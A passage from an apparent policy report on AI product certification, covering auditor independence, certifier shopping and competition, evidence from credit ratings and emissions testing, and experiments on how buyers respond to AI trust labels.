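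This was an investigation, not a certification, but a certifier could face the same pressure. A donor could have replaced the $400,000, but only OpenAI could supply the more than 1,000 internal transcripts that the investigators read. So public or pooled money would not make an evaluator fully independent if the company can still refuse it further access. Illinois has gone further than California here. Its law, which the governor signed in July, requires yearly audits of large frontier developers, although the developers still hire the auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the law gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need.

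### Auditors under the White House accord

The largest AI companies have also promised to hire auditors of their own choice. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord on the safety of advanced models. Under the accord, each company sets up controls, an internal team checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

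Having the auditor report to independent directors is a safeguard because the auditor can raise findings that managers would prefer to hide. But the directors also work for the company, and the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so an auditor may start work before the standards exist. They set no date for the auditors to finish.

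Desai welcomes the accord but objects that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep the promise with a thorough investigation or with a brief review by a firm that also advises it. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties before they start, explain their methods and submit to outside review of their work. Her firm would gain from such rules, but the accord's terms clearly leave the gap she describes.

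Under the accord, the company picks the auditor, pays it, can replace it and decides how much it may examine. Gujarat's auditors worked under the same conditions when they reported 7% of factories over the limit, while the true figure was 59%. The AI companies' auditors may report more honestly if they are large firms with other clients, because they have more to lose. Outsiders won't be able to tell whether the reports are accurate unless someone repeats part of the work.

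### Paying evaluators from a common pool

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes the proposal closest to the Gujarat design. The US government would set up a clearinghouse that accredits AI auditors, collects fees from companies that opt in and assigns an auditor to each audit. The memo objects that AI safety claims still rest on tests by developers or by vendors they select. It argues for private auditors under government oversight on the grounds that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies' independence and expertise.

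Anthropic, which would be among the first companies to pay, supports the idea. Its June 2026 policy framework, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, calls for government or pooled funding so that evaluators can stay "financially independent of any given developer". It also suggests licensing evaluators.

Assigning auditors neutrally removes their reason to please one client, and paying them from a pool of developers' fees makes it hard for a developer to punish an auditor by withholding payment. A pool could also help small companies if fees rose with revenue. The maker of a tutoring app, for example, could then afford an assessment that would otherwise cost it $20,000.

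But an opt-in pool moves some of the pressure to the clearinghouse. If ten developers each pay $1 million a year and one threatens to leave after a harsh report, the clearinghouse could lose 10% of its income, whereas an auditor with three equal clients could lose a third. If fees rise with revenue and one developer supplies half the money, that developer would have more leverage than any of the auditor's clients. A developer that expects a bad result can also decline to join. Multi-year fee commitments would weaken threats to leave, and a large buyer that insists on the clearinghouse's assessment would make developers less likely to stay out.

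Random assignment also has drawbacks. An auditor who understands child safety may know little about biological weapons, and a developer will be reluctant to show its code to a firm it knows nothing about. The clearinghouse could draw at random from a list of auditors qualified for the product, but in a new field that list may have only two or three names. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests requirements for joining a similar list, including strong internal security and a record of testing AI systems by attacking them. It also warns that "funding alone is not enough" and calls for professional rules and a second person to check each piece of work.

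The Gujarat results support that warning. The clearinghouse would need to have other auditors repeat a random share of the tests, and to drop auditors whose results are repeatedly too favourable. If a full assessment costs $20,000, repeating one in five adds an average of $4,000 per product, or 20%.

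## What happens when certifiers compete

A clearinghouse that assigned auditors would take away the applicant's choice of certifier. Most AI developers still have that choice, and economic models give conflicting predictions about its effects. Competition might force certifiers to tell buyers more, or it might help an applicant find the one certifier willing to approve its product.

### Two predictions

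Lizzeri showed that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything, even though the monopoly certifier in his model sold a certificate that carried no information. In the earlier example, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, the monopolist's fee of 0.5 left sellers with nothing. Suppose a rival offers to certify exact quality for 0.1. The seller of a product worth 0.9 can then keep 0.8 by switching. The monopolist can cut its fee, but the best sellers will still leave. That lowers the average quality behind its certificate, so the next-best sellers leave too. If the rivals undercut each other until certification is almost free, nearly every seller ends up with an exact certificate.

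*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) is much more pessimistic. In its model, two honest rating agencies lead to a worse outcome than one, even though they produce more information. A company that wants to sell an investment sees its rating before deciding whether to pay for publication, so if one agency's report is good and another's is bad, it publishes only the good one. Sophisticated investors infer that the missing report was bad, but trusting investors take the published rating at face value. Suppose each agency is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. A bad investment then has a 20% chance of a good report from one agency, but a 36% chance of at least one good report from two. Trusting investors who see that report overpay and buy too much.

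Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, add that the problem is worse for more complex products, because honest certifiers disagree more about them. Suppose a tutoring app deserves a score of 50 and every certifier is right on average. If their scores are typically off by 2 points, the highest of three scores will average about 52. If they are typically off by 10, the highest of three will average about 58 and the highest of five about 62. Laboratories that measure a refrigerator's electricity use should get nearly the same answer, so the manufacturer gains little by asking several of them.

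| Model | Can buyers see refusals? | What buyers believe | Certifiers' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizzeri | Yes, applications are public | They draw the right conclusions | None |
| Bolton and colleagues | No | Some trust any published rating | Some |
| Skreta and Veldkamp | No | They trust published ratings | More for complex products |

The second and third rows describe AI products better because refusals are usually private, a small school may well take a mark at face value, and two honest testers can disagree about the same app.

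In *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, Lerner and Tirole (2006) also let applicants choose a certifier, but they don't predict that verdicts simply become more favorable. Buyers in their model know how friendly each certifier is to applicants. A tough certifier is more likely to refuse, but its approval persuades buyers more. The owner of an attractive product can use a friendly certifier because buyers need little persuading, while the owner of a weaker one may need a tough certifier's approval. Consistent with this, Chiao, Lerner and Tirole found in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* that better technical standards tended to come from bodies friendlier to their sponsors. A friendly certifier's mark on a well-known company's AI product therefore doesn't prove that the product is poor.

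### Applying until someone says yes

Certifier shopping means choosing the certifier most likely to grant the mark. An applicant that doesn't know which certifier that is can apply to each in turn. Suppose each certifier passes an unsafe product 30% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The chance that *n* certifiers all refuse the product is 0.7ⁿ, so the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. This is 30% with one certifier, 66% with three and 83% with five.

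Shopping for a certifier can be profitable even though each application costs money. In the earlier example, the fee was $20,000, the premium $100,000 and the cost of making the product safe $50,000, and a safe product passed 95% of the time. Submitting an unsafe product brings in $30,000 on average, which is more than the fee. If each certifier accepts one application per company, a company facing one or two certifiers does best to fix its product first. With three certifiers, it does best to submit the unsafe product once and fix it only if refused. With five, it does best to submit the unsafe product up to three times before fixing it.

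| Certifiers | Chance that at least one would pass an unsafe product | Applications before the company fixes it | Companies that get the mark without fixing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 66% | 1 | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 3 | 66% |

Although the certifiers in the table are all honest and equally accurate, the mark loses its power to make companies improve simply because companies have more certifiers to apply to.

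Certifiers' mistakes are probably not independent, since they may use similar questions and miss the same faults. Suppose 20% of unsafe apps have a fault that no certifier looks for, and each certifier passes one in eight of the other unsafe apps. Each certifier's false pass rate is still 30%, but an unsafe app's chance of at least one pass is 46% with three certifiers and 59% with five. Shopping for a certifier raises the chance of a pass by less here, because many unsafe apps would pass at the first attempt and the rest are less likely to pass at each attempt. But an applicant that knows one certifier is especially lenient can go there first instead of relying on repeated attempts.

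### What changes if refusals are public

Suppose half of all tutoring apps are safe, and every developer keeps applying until it gets a pass or runs out of certifiers. If schools see only the mark, a marked app has a 76% chance of being safe with one certifier and a 55% chance with five.

Now suppose a public register lists every application and its result. An app with one pass and no refusals still has a 76% chance of being safe. With one pass and one refusal, the chance is 18%, well below the 50% for an untested app. With one pass and two refusals, it is under 2%. After a refusal, a company would be unlikely to pay $20,000 for a second verdict, because even a pass would leave it with a worse record than an untested app. It faces the same choice as it did with a single certifier, and does best to fix the product first.

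The register would penalize the 5% of safe apps that a certifier refuses by mistake. Such an app would need three passes from other certifiers, costing $60,000, to bring schools' confidence back to 69%. A fair register would let the developer explain a refusal and would record which version the certifier tested, so that schools could judge a repaired version separately. It would also have to link the versions, or a developer could change a few words in the app and present it as new.

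Competition alone won't lead certifiers to publish their refusals. Farhi and colleagues find that certifiers with strict standards keep refusals secret whether or not they have rivals, because applicants avoid a certifier that would expose them. In their model, this happens because sellers choose the certifier, and it would happen even if sellers paid nothing. The certifiers wouldn't agree among themselves to publish refusals either, since that would make all of them less attractive to sellers. In 2009 the College Board, which runs the SAT university entrance test in the United States, began letting students choose which scores to send to colleges. The rival ACT had long had a similar policy, and critics asked whether the College Board was worried about losing market share.

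So a scheme owner, a government or a large buyer would have to impose the register. Farhi and colleagues show that compulsory publication can make sellers better off as a group, because fewer of them risk applying to the demanding certifier and buyers become less suspicious of products with the easier mark. The effect on buyers is mixed. If more sellers go straight to the easier certifier, buyers learn less about which products are excellent. The argument for publication is stronger when some buyers are trusting. Bolton and colleagues model such buyers and find that publishing every rating and making companies pay upfront would remove both shopping for ratings and the agencies' reason to inflate them. They warn, though, that an agency paid upfront may put less effort into being accurate.

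Applicants could also get around a register that covers only formal applications. Farhi and colleagues describe rating agencies that sold "pre-rating assessments", in which a company learned how a planned transaction might affect its rating. An AI developer could pay for a similar informal review and apply only if the result was encouraging. To prevent this, the register would have to include any paid review by a firm that also certifies.

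### Evidence from credit ratings

For decades, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the business of rating how likely companies are to repay their bonds. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied what happened as a third agency, Fitch, grew. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and road transport. Because Fitch's growth varied this way, the researchers could compare the older agencies' ratings across industries and years with more or less competition.

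A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's market share was associated with higher ratings from the older agencies, equivalent to upgrading one company in five by one step, such as from A− to A. When each company was compared with itself over time, the estimate fell to one in nine and was less certain. For individual bonds, the estimate was about one in 17.

Ratings also became less informative. In one calculation, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer "investment grade", compared with only 2.2 times when Fitch's share was high. Company accounts predicted defaults no worse in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, which suggests that defaults there were not simply harder to predict.

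Moody's and S&P rated almost every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, even if the issuer refused to pay. A company could not suppress a bad rating by going elsewhere, so shopping doesn't explain these results. Becker and Milbourn think it more likely that the older agencies became less careful because they had less future profit to protect. In the earlier bribery example, a certifier with future profits worth $1 million stayed honest if the chance of exposure was at least 10%. If five certifiers divided those profits equally, the chance would have to be at least 50%. A public register of refusals would not solve this problem.

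The finding on rating levels is disputed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and rating levels after controlling for industry differences that the earlier study may have missed. Fitch did not enter industries at random, so neither study can settle the question as an experiment could.

Competition has had better results elsewhere. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of insurance companies' ratings, which became more informative when S&P began to compete with the established agency, A.M. Best. They also cite evidence that competition helps among analysts who advise investors on shares. Those analysts earn their money indirectly from investors, not from the companies they assess, and their short-term forecasts soon turn out right or wrong. AI certifiers are usually paid by the companies they assess, and it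 usually takes longer to find out whether their judgments were right.

### Evidence from vehicle emissions tests

Emissions tests are closer to certification, because a vehicle passes or fails and its owner can take it to another garage. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests by more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors passed vehicles at higher rates. They were also more likely to lose customers whose vehicles they failed, which gave them a commercial reason to be lenient.

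The researchers didn't assign competitors to garages at random, so some of the difference could come from the kinds of places where garages cluster. But garages lost customers after failed tests, which supports the researchers' explanation. The rules restricted what garages could charge, which left them fewer ways to compete. AI certifiers can cut their prices, so they may feel less pressure to compete by being lenient.

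The garages all gave the same official pass, so nobody who saw it could tell whether the garage was strict or lenient. A similar problem can arise with ISO/IEC 42001, because many certifiers audit companies against the same standard. If five certifiers share a mark's reputation equally, one that passes a weak applicant keeps the whole fee but bears only a fifth of the damage to that reputation. Accreditation is meant to prevent this. AIUC-1 is less exposed to this problem because AIUC issues all the certificates itself, although audit firms still compete to review the evidence.

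### Rival labels with different standards

Certifiers can also compete by setting different standards, each with its own label. *Competing Environmental Labels* (Fischer and Lyon, 2014) models a market in which an environmental group and an industry can each create a label. Even if both labels are accurate, the two together can do less for the environment than the group's label alone.

A similar result is possible for AI. Suppose ten tutoring apps each cause five serious incidents a year. A demanding mark earns a developer $80,000 and requires changes that reduce incidents to one a year per app. The changes would cost four of the developers $50,000 each and the other six $90,000, so only the first four seek the mark, and the total falls from 50 incidents to 34. The industry then introduces an easier mark that earns $45,000, costs $10,000 to meet and reduces incidents to four per app. The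 four developers with the demanding mark would make $35,000 from the easier one instead of $30,000, so they switch. The other six also adopt it. All ten apps now have a mark, but the total rises to 40 incidents.

If the easier mark reduced incidents to three per app, the total would be 30, fewer than with the demanding mark alone. Adding an easier mark can therefore help if it brings in many companies that would otherwise do nothing and its standard requires a real improvement.

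Competition is more likely to weaken certification when buyers confuse the marks. If schools can't remember which mark is stricter, they will pay the same for products with either one, and developers will have no reason to pay for the stricter mark. The stricter certifier must then lower its standard or lose applicants, even if all its verdicts are honest.

### How many AI marks compete

At least ten organisations offer some form of AI certification, including Digital Promise, UL Solutions, Nemko Digital, AIQA Global, TÜV SÜD, AIUC, IEEE, TrustArc and HITRUST, as well as the certifiers that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Only some of them compete for the same applicant. For example, the first uses of TÜV SÜD's mark are sliding doors and warehouse vehicles, so it is not an alternative for a tutoring app. The app's developer could consider Digital Promise, UL 3115, Nemko or AIQA's product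 seal, and AIUC-1 if the app counts as an agent. These marks examine such different things that a school could easily mistake a review of paperwork for a test of the app.

At least eight initiatives are trying to create a globally recognised label for work made without AI, according to Digital Watch's *Human made labels emerge as industries react to AI expansion*. Some let creators download a badge with little or no checking, while others charge for an audit by analysts who use AI-detection software. They also define "human made" differently, which is hard to avoid when everyday software contains AI. A reader who sees such badges on two books may not know that only one of the authors was audited.

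Neither group of labels has existed long enough to show inflation, in which certifiers grant more passes even though products are no better. A badge that anyone can download has a low standard, but that standard may have been low from the start. For the AI marks, inflation is a prediction based on theory and on other industries. It is plausible because applicants choose and pay their certifiers, refusals are mostly hidden, tests are noisy, and harms can take years to appear.

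A researcher could test the prediction by sending the same set of apps, some with planted faults, to several certifiers and repeating the test a year later. If the certifiers that missed the most faults also gained the most customers, that would be good evidence that applicants shop for lenient certifiers. Pass rates alone would not be enough, since they should also rise when applicants make their products safer.

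### The case for competition

A single certifier would end certifier shopping, but it would bring back the problems of monopoly. In the earlier example, the monopolist that certified exact quality left half the market uncertified. If competition drove the fee down from 0.25 to 0.05, sellers would get 90% of products certified. Small AI developers would probably gain the most.

A monopoly certifier isn't necessarily more honest than competing ones. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, inflating a rating earns a monopoly agency more than it earns either of two rivals, because a second good report adds less value than the first. But the monopolist usually has more future business to lose, which gives it a stronger reason to be honest. Two honest agencies are better than one that inflates its ratings, but that comparison arises in the model only when few investors take ratings at face value.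 Competition can also make losing a good reputation more damaging, because customers can switch to another certifier.

Fast certification matters more for AI than for most products. If a developer replaces its model every two months, an eight-week assessment may finish just as the tested version goes out of use. A rival certifier that takes one week would be far more useful if its test were nearly as good. Farhi and colleagues consider certifiers that enter a market by giving faster but less accurate verdicts. An applicant with an unsafe product would value both the speed and the greater chance of being certified by mistake.

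Nobody yet knows the best way to test an AI product, which is probably the strongest reason to have several certifiers. For example, buyers can learn whether AIUC-1's quarterly tests work better than yearly audits only if both are on offer. One certifier might find faults in long test conversations that don't appear in short ones, and the others could then start running long tests too. A monopolist with a poor method would have less reason to look for a better one.

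The benefits of competition depend on what certifiers compete over. If applicants can compare only prices, waiting times and the chance of a pass, they have little reason to choose a careful certifier. A scheme owner could test the certifiers itself by giving them products with planted faults and publishing how many each one caught. If one certifier found nine faults in ten and another found five, schools would have a reason to pay more for apps the first had passed, which would give developers a reason to choose the stricter certifier.

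## Whether buyers notice, understand and act on a mark

Publishing how many planted faults each certifier caught would reward careful certifiers only if schools read the figures and used them to choose apps. Similarly, the mark itself works only if buyers notice it, form some idea of what it means, and pay more or choose a different product because of it. Surveys, experiments and sales records give different impressions of how many buyers do all three.

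### How attention enters the premium

The earlier examples mostly treated the premium, *P*, as a fixed sum, but it comes from many separate purchases. Suppose an AI product has 100,000 buyers, and the mark brings in $5 of extra profit from each buyer who responds to it. *P* is then $100,000 if 20% of buyers respond, and $50,000 if 10% do.

In the earlier example, the test passed 95% of safe products and 30% of unsafe ones, the fee was $20,000, and making the product safe cost $50,000. A premium of $100,000 was enough to make the company improve its product. If buyers respond half as strongly and the premium falls to $50,000, the maker of an unsafe product would expect to lose $22,500 by improving it and $5,000 by submitting it unchanged, so it doesn't apply. The maker of a product that was already safe still expects to gain $27,500 and applies. The mark would therefore still distinguish safe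 products from unsafe ones, but it would no longer give companies enough reason to make unsafe products safe.

| Buyers who respond | Premium | Maker of an already-safe product | Maker of an unsafe product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $15,000 | Stays out | Stays out |
| 10% | $50,000 | Applies | Stays out |
| 14% | $70,000 | Applies | Applies without improving |
| 20% | $100,000 | Applies | Improves, then applies |

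More attention from buyers can do harm over part of this range. At a 14% response, the maker of an unsafe product expects to gain $1,000 by submitting it unchanged and would lose $3,500 by improving it. A publicity campaign that raised the response from 10% to 14% would therefore put the mark on some unsafe products without making any of them safer. Improving the product becomes profitable at about 15%. A better test would remove the problem. If it wrongly passed only 10% of unsafe products, nobody would submit one unchanged until the premium reached $200,000.

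The response rate depends on how many buyers notice the mark, understand it and act on it. If half of buyers notice the mark, four in five of those think it concerns safety, and half of those change what they buy, the response rate is 20%. If only a quarter notice it and the other proportions stay the same, the rate is 10%.

### Noticing the mark

People say certification matters to them. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) cites survey data on investors who had used robo-advisers (automated investment advisers). About 71% of these investors called certifications or professional designations very important when looking for a financial adviser. But asking about certification draws attention to it, and shoppers get no such prompt.

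Most experiments can't measure noticing either, because they put the label in front of people. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) explained the label to participants in advance and replaced anyone who failed an attention check. Participants then saw each product with its label for four seconds before any questions appeared. This method is well suited to measuring how people respond to a label they have seen, but not how many buyers would respond in the market. If 40% of participants responded to a mark, but only a quarter of real buyers noticed it, about 10% of buyers would respond.

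Sales records come closest to measuring buyers' attention to a mark. Houde's *How Consumers Respond to Product Certification and the Value of Energy Information* (2018) examined refrigerator purchases in the United States, where shoppers could see both the Energy Star label and an estimate of running costs. Some buyers relied on the label and would pay much more for it than the energy savings were worth. Others responded to energy costs but apparently not to the label, and a third group responded to neither.

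The records can't show whether people in that last group overlooked the label or saw it and didn't care. This doesn't matter to the manufacturer, since neither kind of buyer adds to the premium. It is harder to generalize to AI from the buyers who responded to energy costs, because they had a dollar figure to work with and a school has no comparable figure for the incidents a tutoring app will cause. Some careful buyers might rely on the mark instead, while others might ignore safety because they can't compare it.

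A new mark also has to compete with other marks for attention. Harbaugh and Rasmusen mention an index that tracked 363 eco-label schemes in 2009. Few shoppers could have known what more than a handful of them meant.

### What people take a mark to mean

Buyers can read more into a mark than it certifies. WebTrust, an early web seal, vouched for an online shop's business and security practices. According to Tausch and colleagues, Houston and Taylor found in 1999 that the seal instead raised shoppers' expectations of the products. Buyers could similarly take an AI mark for good paperwork as a sign that the product itself is good.

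*The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay* (Johnson, Blythe and colleagues, 2020) studied labels for connected devices such as security cameras and smart televisions. Participants' written comments did not suggest that the labels gave them a false sense of security. But people who have just spent several minutes comparing security labels are probably more careful than people in a shop. Security is also a narrower idea than "trustworthy AI", so a security label is harder to misread.

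*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) compared several seals for AI systems. Participants understood the verification seal least, although verification was what they most wanted.

Tausch and colleagues found something similar with formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that software behaves in a stated way for every possible input. Participants who read that a robo-adviser came with such a proof were more confident that they knew how it worked, with an average rating of 3.30 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.95 among those given no information about quality checks. The proof concerned whether the adviser respected a client's preferences, and few participants could have followed it. They may have mistaken knowing what the adviser would do for knowing how it worked.

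Labels don't ease every concern, though. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 in Switzerland. They found that labels could ease concerns about data and privacy, but concerns about how well an AI system performs were harder to address. A school might likewise accept a mark as evidence that an app protects pupils' data but still want to test the app's explanations before trusting them.

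Buyers who misunderstand a mark may not pay any less for it. A buyer who mistakes a review of paperwork for a safety test may pay the same $5 premium as one who has read the standard. The company then earns money for safety that nobody tested, and that money gives it no reason to fix faults the certifier doesn't look for. Describing the mark accurately might lower sales of marked products for a while, but it would tie the premium to what the certifier examines.

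### Whether a label raises trust when it certifies little

In the most favourable experiments, a label raises trust even though people learn very little about the assessment behind it. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) asked participants to imagine applying for a job at a company that used a fictional AI system to screen applications. Some saw a "trustworthy AI" label and a short explanation of it, but no participant saw any test results.

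| Experiment | Participants | Label | Change in trust (seven-point scale) | Change in intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128, recruited through social media and messages | Simple | +0.8 to +1.0 | +1.1 |
| 2 | 232, recruited the same way | Simple | +1.5 to +2.1 | +2.2 |
| 2 | Same | Lists seven principles | +2.0 to +2.6 | +2.5 |
| 3 | 846, recruited to represent the UK population | Lists seven principles | +0.8 to +1.0 | +0.6 |

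The UK experiment's figures are for a low-stakes system that recommended music. The effects were not significantly different for the system that screened job applicants. Scharowski et al. had found that labels mattered more when the stakes were high, so it remains unsettled whether the stakes change a label's effect.

The UK sample gives the most credible estimates, and the label's effect on intention there was about a quarter of the same label's effect in experiment 2. Even that may overstate what a label adds. Participants in the comparison group may have trusted the system less because they read that it "has not received a certification label", a warning that buyers don't get when a product simply has no label.

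Experiment 2 bears most directly on whether the content of a certification matters. The longer label added the names of seven principles, and trust rose by a further 0.4 to 0.6 points over the simple label. Participants could reasonably give the names some weight, since they indicated what the experts had supposedly considered. But a lax certifier could print the same seven principles, and participants could not have told its label from a strict certifier's.

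Pfeuffer showed 100 people in Germany and Austria imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label for trustworthiness. Participants read about the label's seven criteria, but not how well a product had to do to earn a green light. Their trust and intention to use the products still rose from red to yellow to green. Pfeuffer paired labels with product pictures at random, so the products' appearance can't explain the pattern. Advertising slogans had no effect on trust, which suggests that people didn't treat the label as more marketing. The label did not change how people rated the brand, so a developer might have to certify each product to benefit from the mark.

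Other experiments found no such effect. Tausch and colleagues gave each of 520 people either a human adviser or a robo-adviser that came with no information about checks, a TÜV certification, or a mathematical proof. Trust in the certified robo-adviser averaged 3.06 on a five-point scale, not significantly different from the 3.16 for the one with no information about checks. Wischnewski and colleagues also found that seals generally didn't change trust, except among people who trusted the organisation that issued them.

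The wording may explain part of this disagreement. Participants with the TÜV-certified adviser read that certification "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". The labels that raised trust came with a more general claim that experts had found the system trustworthy. If wording is the reason, a certifier that explains the limits of its test may earn less trust than one that makes a vaguer claim. The experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of wording, but a researcher could easily test it by showing people the same mark with and without the caveat.

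*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), which reviews the mixed evidence on AI labels, describes another explanation, a theory that labels help most when a system already seems moderately trustworthy and do little for systems that people already trust or strongly distrust. If the theory is right, a mark would do more for an unknown maker of tutoring apps than for a famous one.

Once people use a product, their experience may affect their trust more than its label does. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI, describes an experiment with 644 people on an AI system for identifying bacterial infestations. Certification raised trust and made people less vigilant before they used the system, but these effects weakened once they had used it. Tausch and colleagues similarly found that news of a profit or a loss affected trust far more than certification had. This is reassuring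 when experience reveals a product's faults, but people could also come to trust a pleasant tutoring app that leaks data.

### From stated trust to choices

A company earns money from trust only if buyers act on it. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer 2025), 102 people rated imaginary products with data security labels, some written and some in traffic-light form. The written labels produced more trust, but people said they would pay a larger premium for a better rating when it appeared in traffic-light form. A scheme owner that chose between the designs by measuring trust alone would therefore have picked the one with the smaller premium.

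*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people interacted with an AI system that tended to flatter and agree with its users. Some saw a warning about this tendency. The warnings lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and people said they were less likely to return. But the warnings had little effect on how far the system's advice influenced them, so measuring only trust would have overstated how well they worked. This evidence is indirect, because a warning differs from a safety mark.

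Tausch and colleagues asked participants for an opinion, and also asked them to imagine inheriting €100,000 and choose how much to let the adviser invest.

| Adviser | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|
| Robo-adviser, no information about checks | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Robo-adviser, certified | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Robo-adviser, mathematically verified | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human | €59,696 | €62,500 |

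The differences among the three robo-advisers were not statistically significant, but certification could still have had an effect. People's choices varied so widely that, with about 130 people in each group, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about €5,000 to a gain of about €10,000 from certification. A gain of about €10,000 would matter a great deal to a company. The money was imaginary, so participants had no reason to look closely at the certificate.

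In experiments on connected devices, people were more clearly willing to pay. Johnson and colleagues had people choose between devices that differed in price, features and security label. Participants were more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, unless the label implied weak security. They would generally pay most for better features, but for two of the labels they would pay just as much for security. In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (2023), Emami-Naeini and colleagues gave 180 people a financial reason to state honestly what they would pay. Participants would pay a significant premium for better security and privacy practices. The premium was largest for cloud storage that did not identify the user and smallest for a more secure way of logging in, mainly because people found that login method inconvenient.

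That last result matters for AI safety because safer products can be more annoying. A tutoring app that withholds the answer until a pupil has tried the problem may earn a mark and still lose customers to an app that gives the answer immediately.

*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) studied choices in a simulated market for AI products, some of which were low-quality in ways buyers couldn't see. Its results suggest that even partial disclosure can improve people's decisions. But a simulated market also puts the information in front of the buyer. The evidence from real shops comes mainly from products such as refrigerators, where Energy Star models sold for 1–6% more. On a $10 app, a premium of that size would be 10 to 60 cents, far below the $5 in the example above. Even if all 100,000 buyers paid the extra 60 cents, they would add only $60,000 in revenue.

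### What buyers infer from a missing mark

In both of Pfeuffer's experiments, participants rated unlabelled products about the same as products with a yellow light. The theory of disclosure assumes that buyers treat a missing label as a bad sign, but these participants did not.

This would undermine a voluntary traffic-light scheme. A maker gains by displaying a green light, gains nothing by displaying a yellow one, and would do better to remove a red one and let buyers assume the product is average. Buyers would then see green lights and unlabelled products, much as they would with a pass/fail mark. Pfeuffer argues that labels with several levels inform people better than a simple pass, but this advantage depends on makers having to display bad results.

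Telling buyers that a product lacks the mark may make them more suspicious of it. In their UK experiment, de Almeida and colleagues showed some participants one AI system with the label and another without it. People who had seen the labelled system trusted the unlabelled one less and were less willing to use it. All of them had read that the unlabelled system had not received a label. Comparison websites and app stores could have the same effect by listing products as "not certified", but a label on one product's packaging probably wouldn't make buyers more suspicious of other products.

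When buyers become suspicious of unmarked products, companies have a stronger incentive to seek a mark, whether or not it reliably indicates safety. Suppose a mark earns a company $5 from each buyer who prefers marked products, and going without one loses the company another $3 from each buyer who has become suspicious of unmarked products. The mark is then worth $8 per responding buyer, and a 10% response makes *P* $80,000 instead of $50,000. In the example above, that is just enough to make improvement pay. With a worse test, the same $3 loss would push makers of unsafe products to buy the mark without improving their products.

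### How misreading can keep a poor rating in business

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, show that a rating can be expensive and widely bought even when people struggle to interpret it. In their model, companies pay for ratings to impress investors. Each company knows its own value, but investors read its rating with some random error.

Because investors can't read ratings exactly, they partly confuse the weakest company that finds a rating worth buying with the better companies that also bought one, and they value it too highly. These errors make ratings attractive to weak companies. As more weak companies buy ratings, the companies left without ratings are weaker on average, and investors think even less of them.

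If investors made no reading errors, any positive fee would leave some companies unrated. When investors do make errors, every company may buy a rating. For example, suppose companies are worth $10 million on average, with a standard deviation of $1 million. If the typical reading error is also $1 million and a rating costs $1 million, the model's only equilibrium is for all companies to buy one.

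Above a critical fee, the model has two possible outcomes. In one, only strong companies buy ratings, and demand falls as the fee rises, as usual. In the other, most companies buy ratings, and more of them buy at higher fees. In the second case, a company will pay a higher fee only if going without a rating has become more damaging, and that is most damaging when only the very worst companies are unrated.

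In the most extreme case, companies secretly choose how hard their ratings will be to read before they learn their own value. They make the ratings unreadable, so investors learn only that a company bought one. About 86% of companies still buy a rating, for roughly $1.85 million each. Investors value the rated companies at $10.26 million on average and the rest at $8.40 million. After paying the fee, the rated companies are also left with about $8.40 million. Without ratings, investors would have valued every company at $10 million. The certifier collects the difference, an average of $1.6 million per company in the market.

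No company can escape by refusing to pay, because investors would then assume it was among the worst 14%. The outcome depends on what investors expect, and at the same fee the market could also settle with only 14% of companies buying. But Bertomeu and colleagues selected the outcome in which 86% buy by using a rule that favours companies over the certifier, so they were not looking for the worst case for companies.

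They offer the model to explain why many large companies buy ratings of their environmental and social performance that critics call costly and unreliable. They also find that stricter rules on the quality of ratings may reduce the number of companies that buy them. So if fewer AI products are certified after a scheme tightens its test, that would be only weak evidence that the change was a mistake.

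### How far the model applies to consumers

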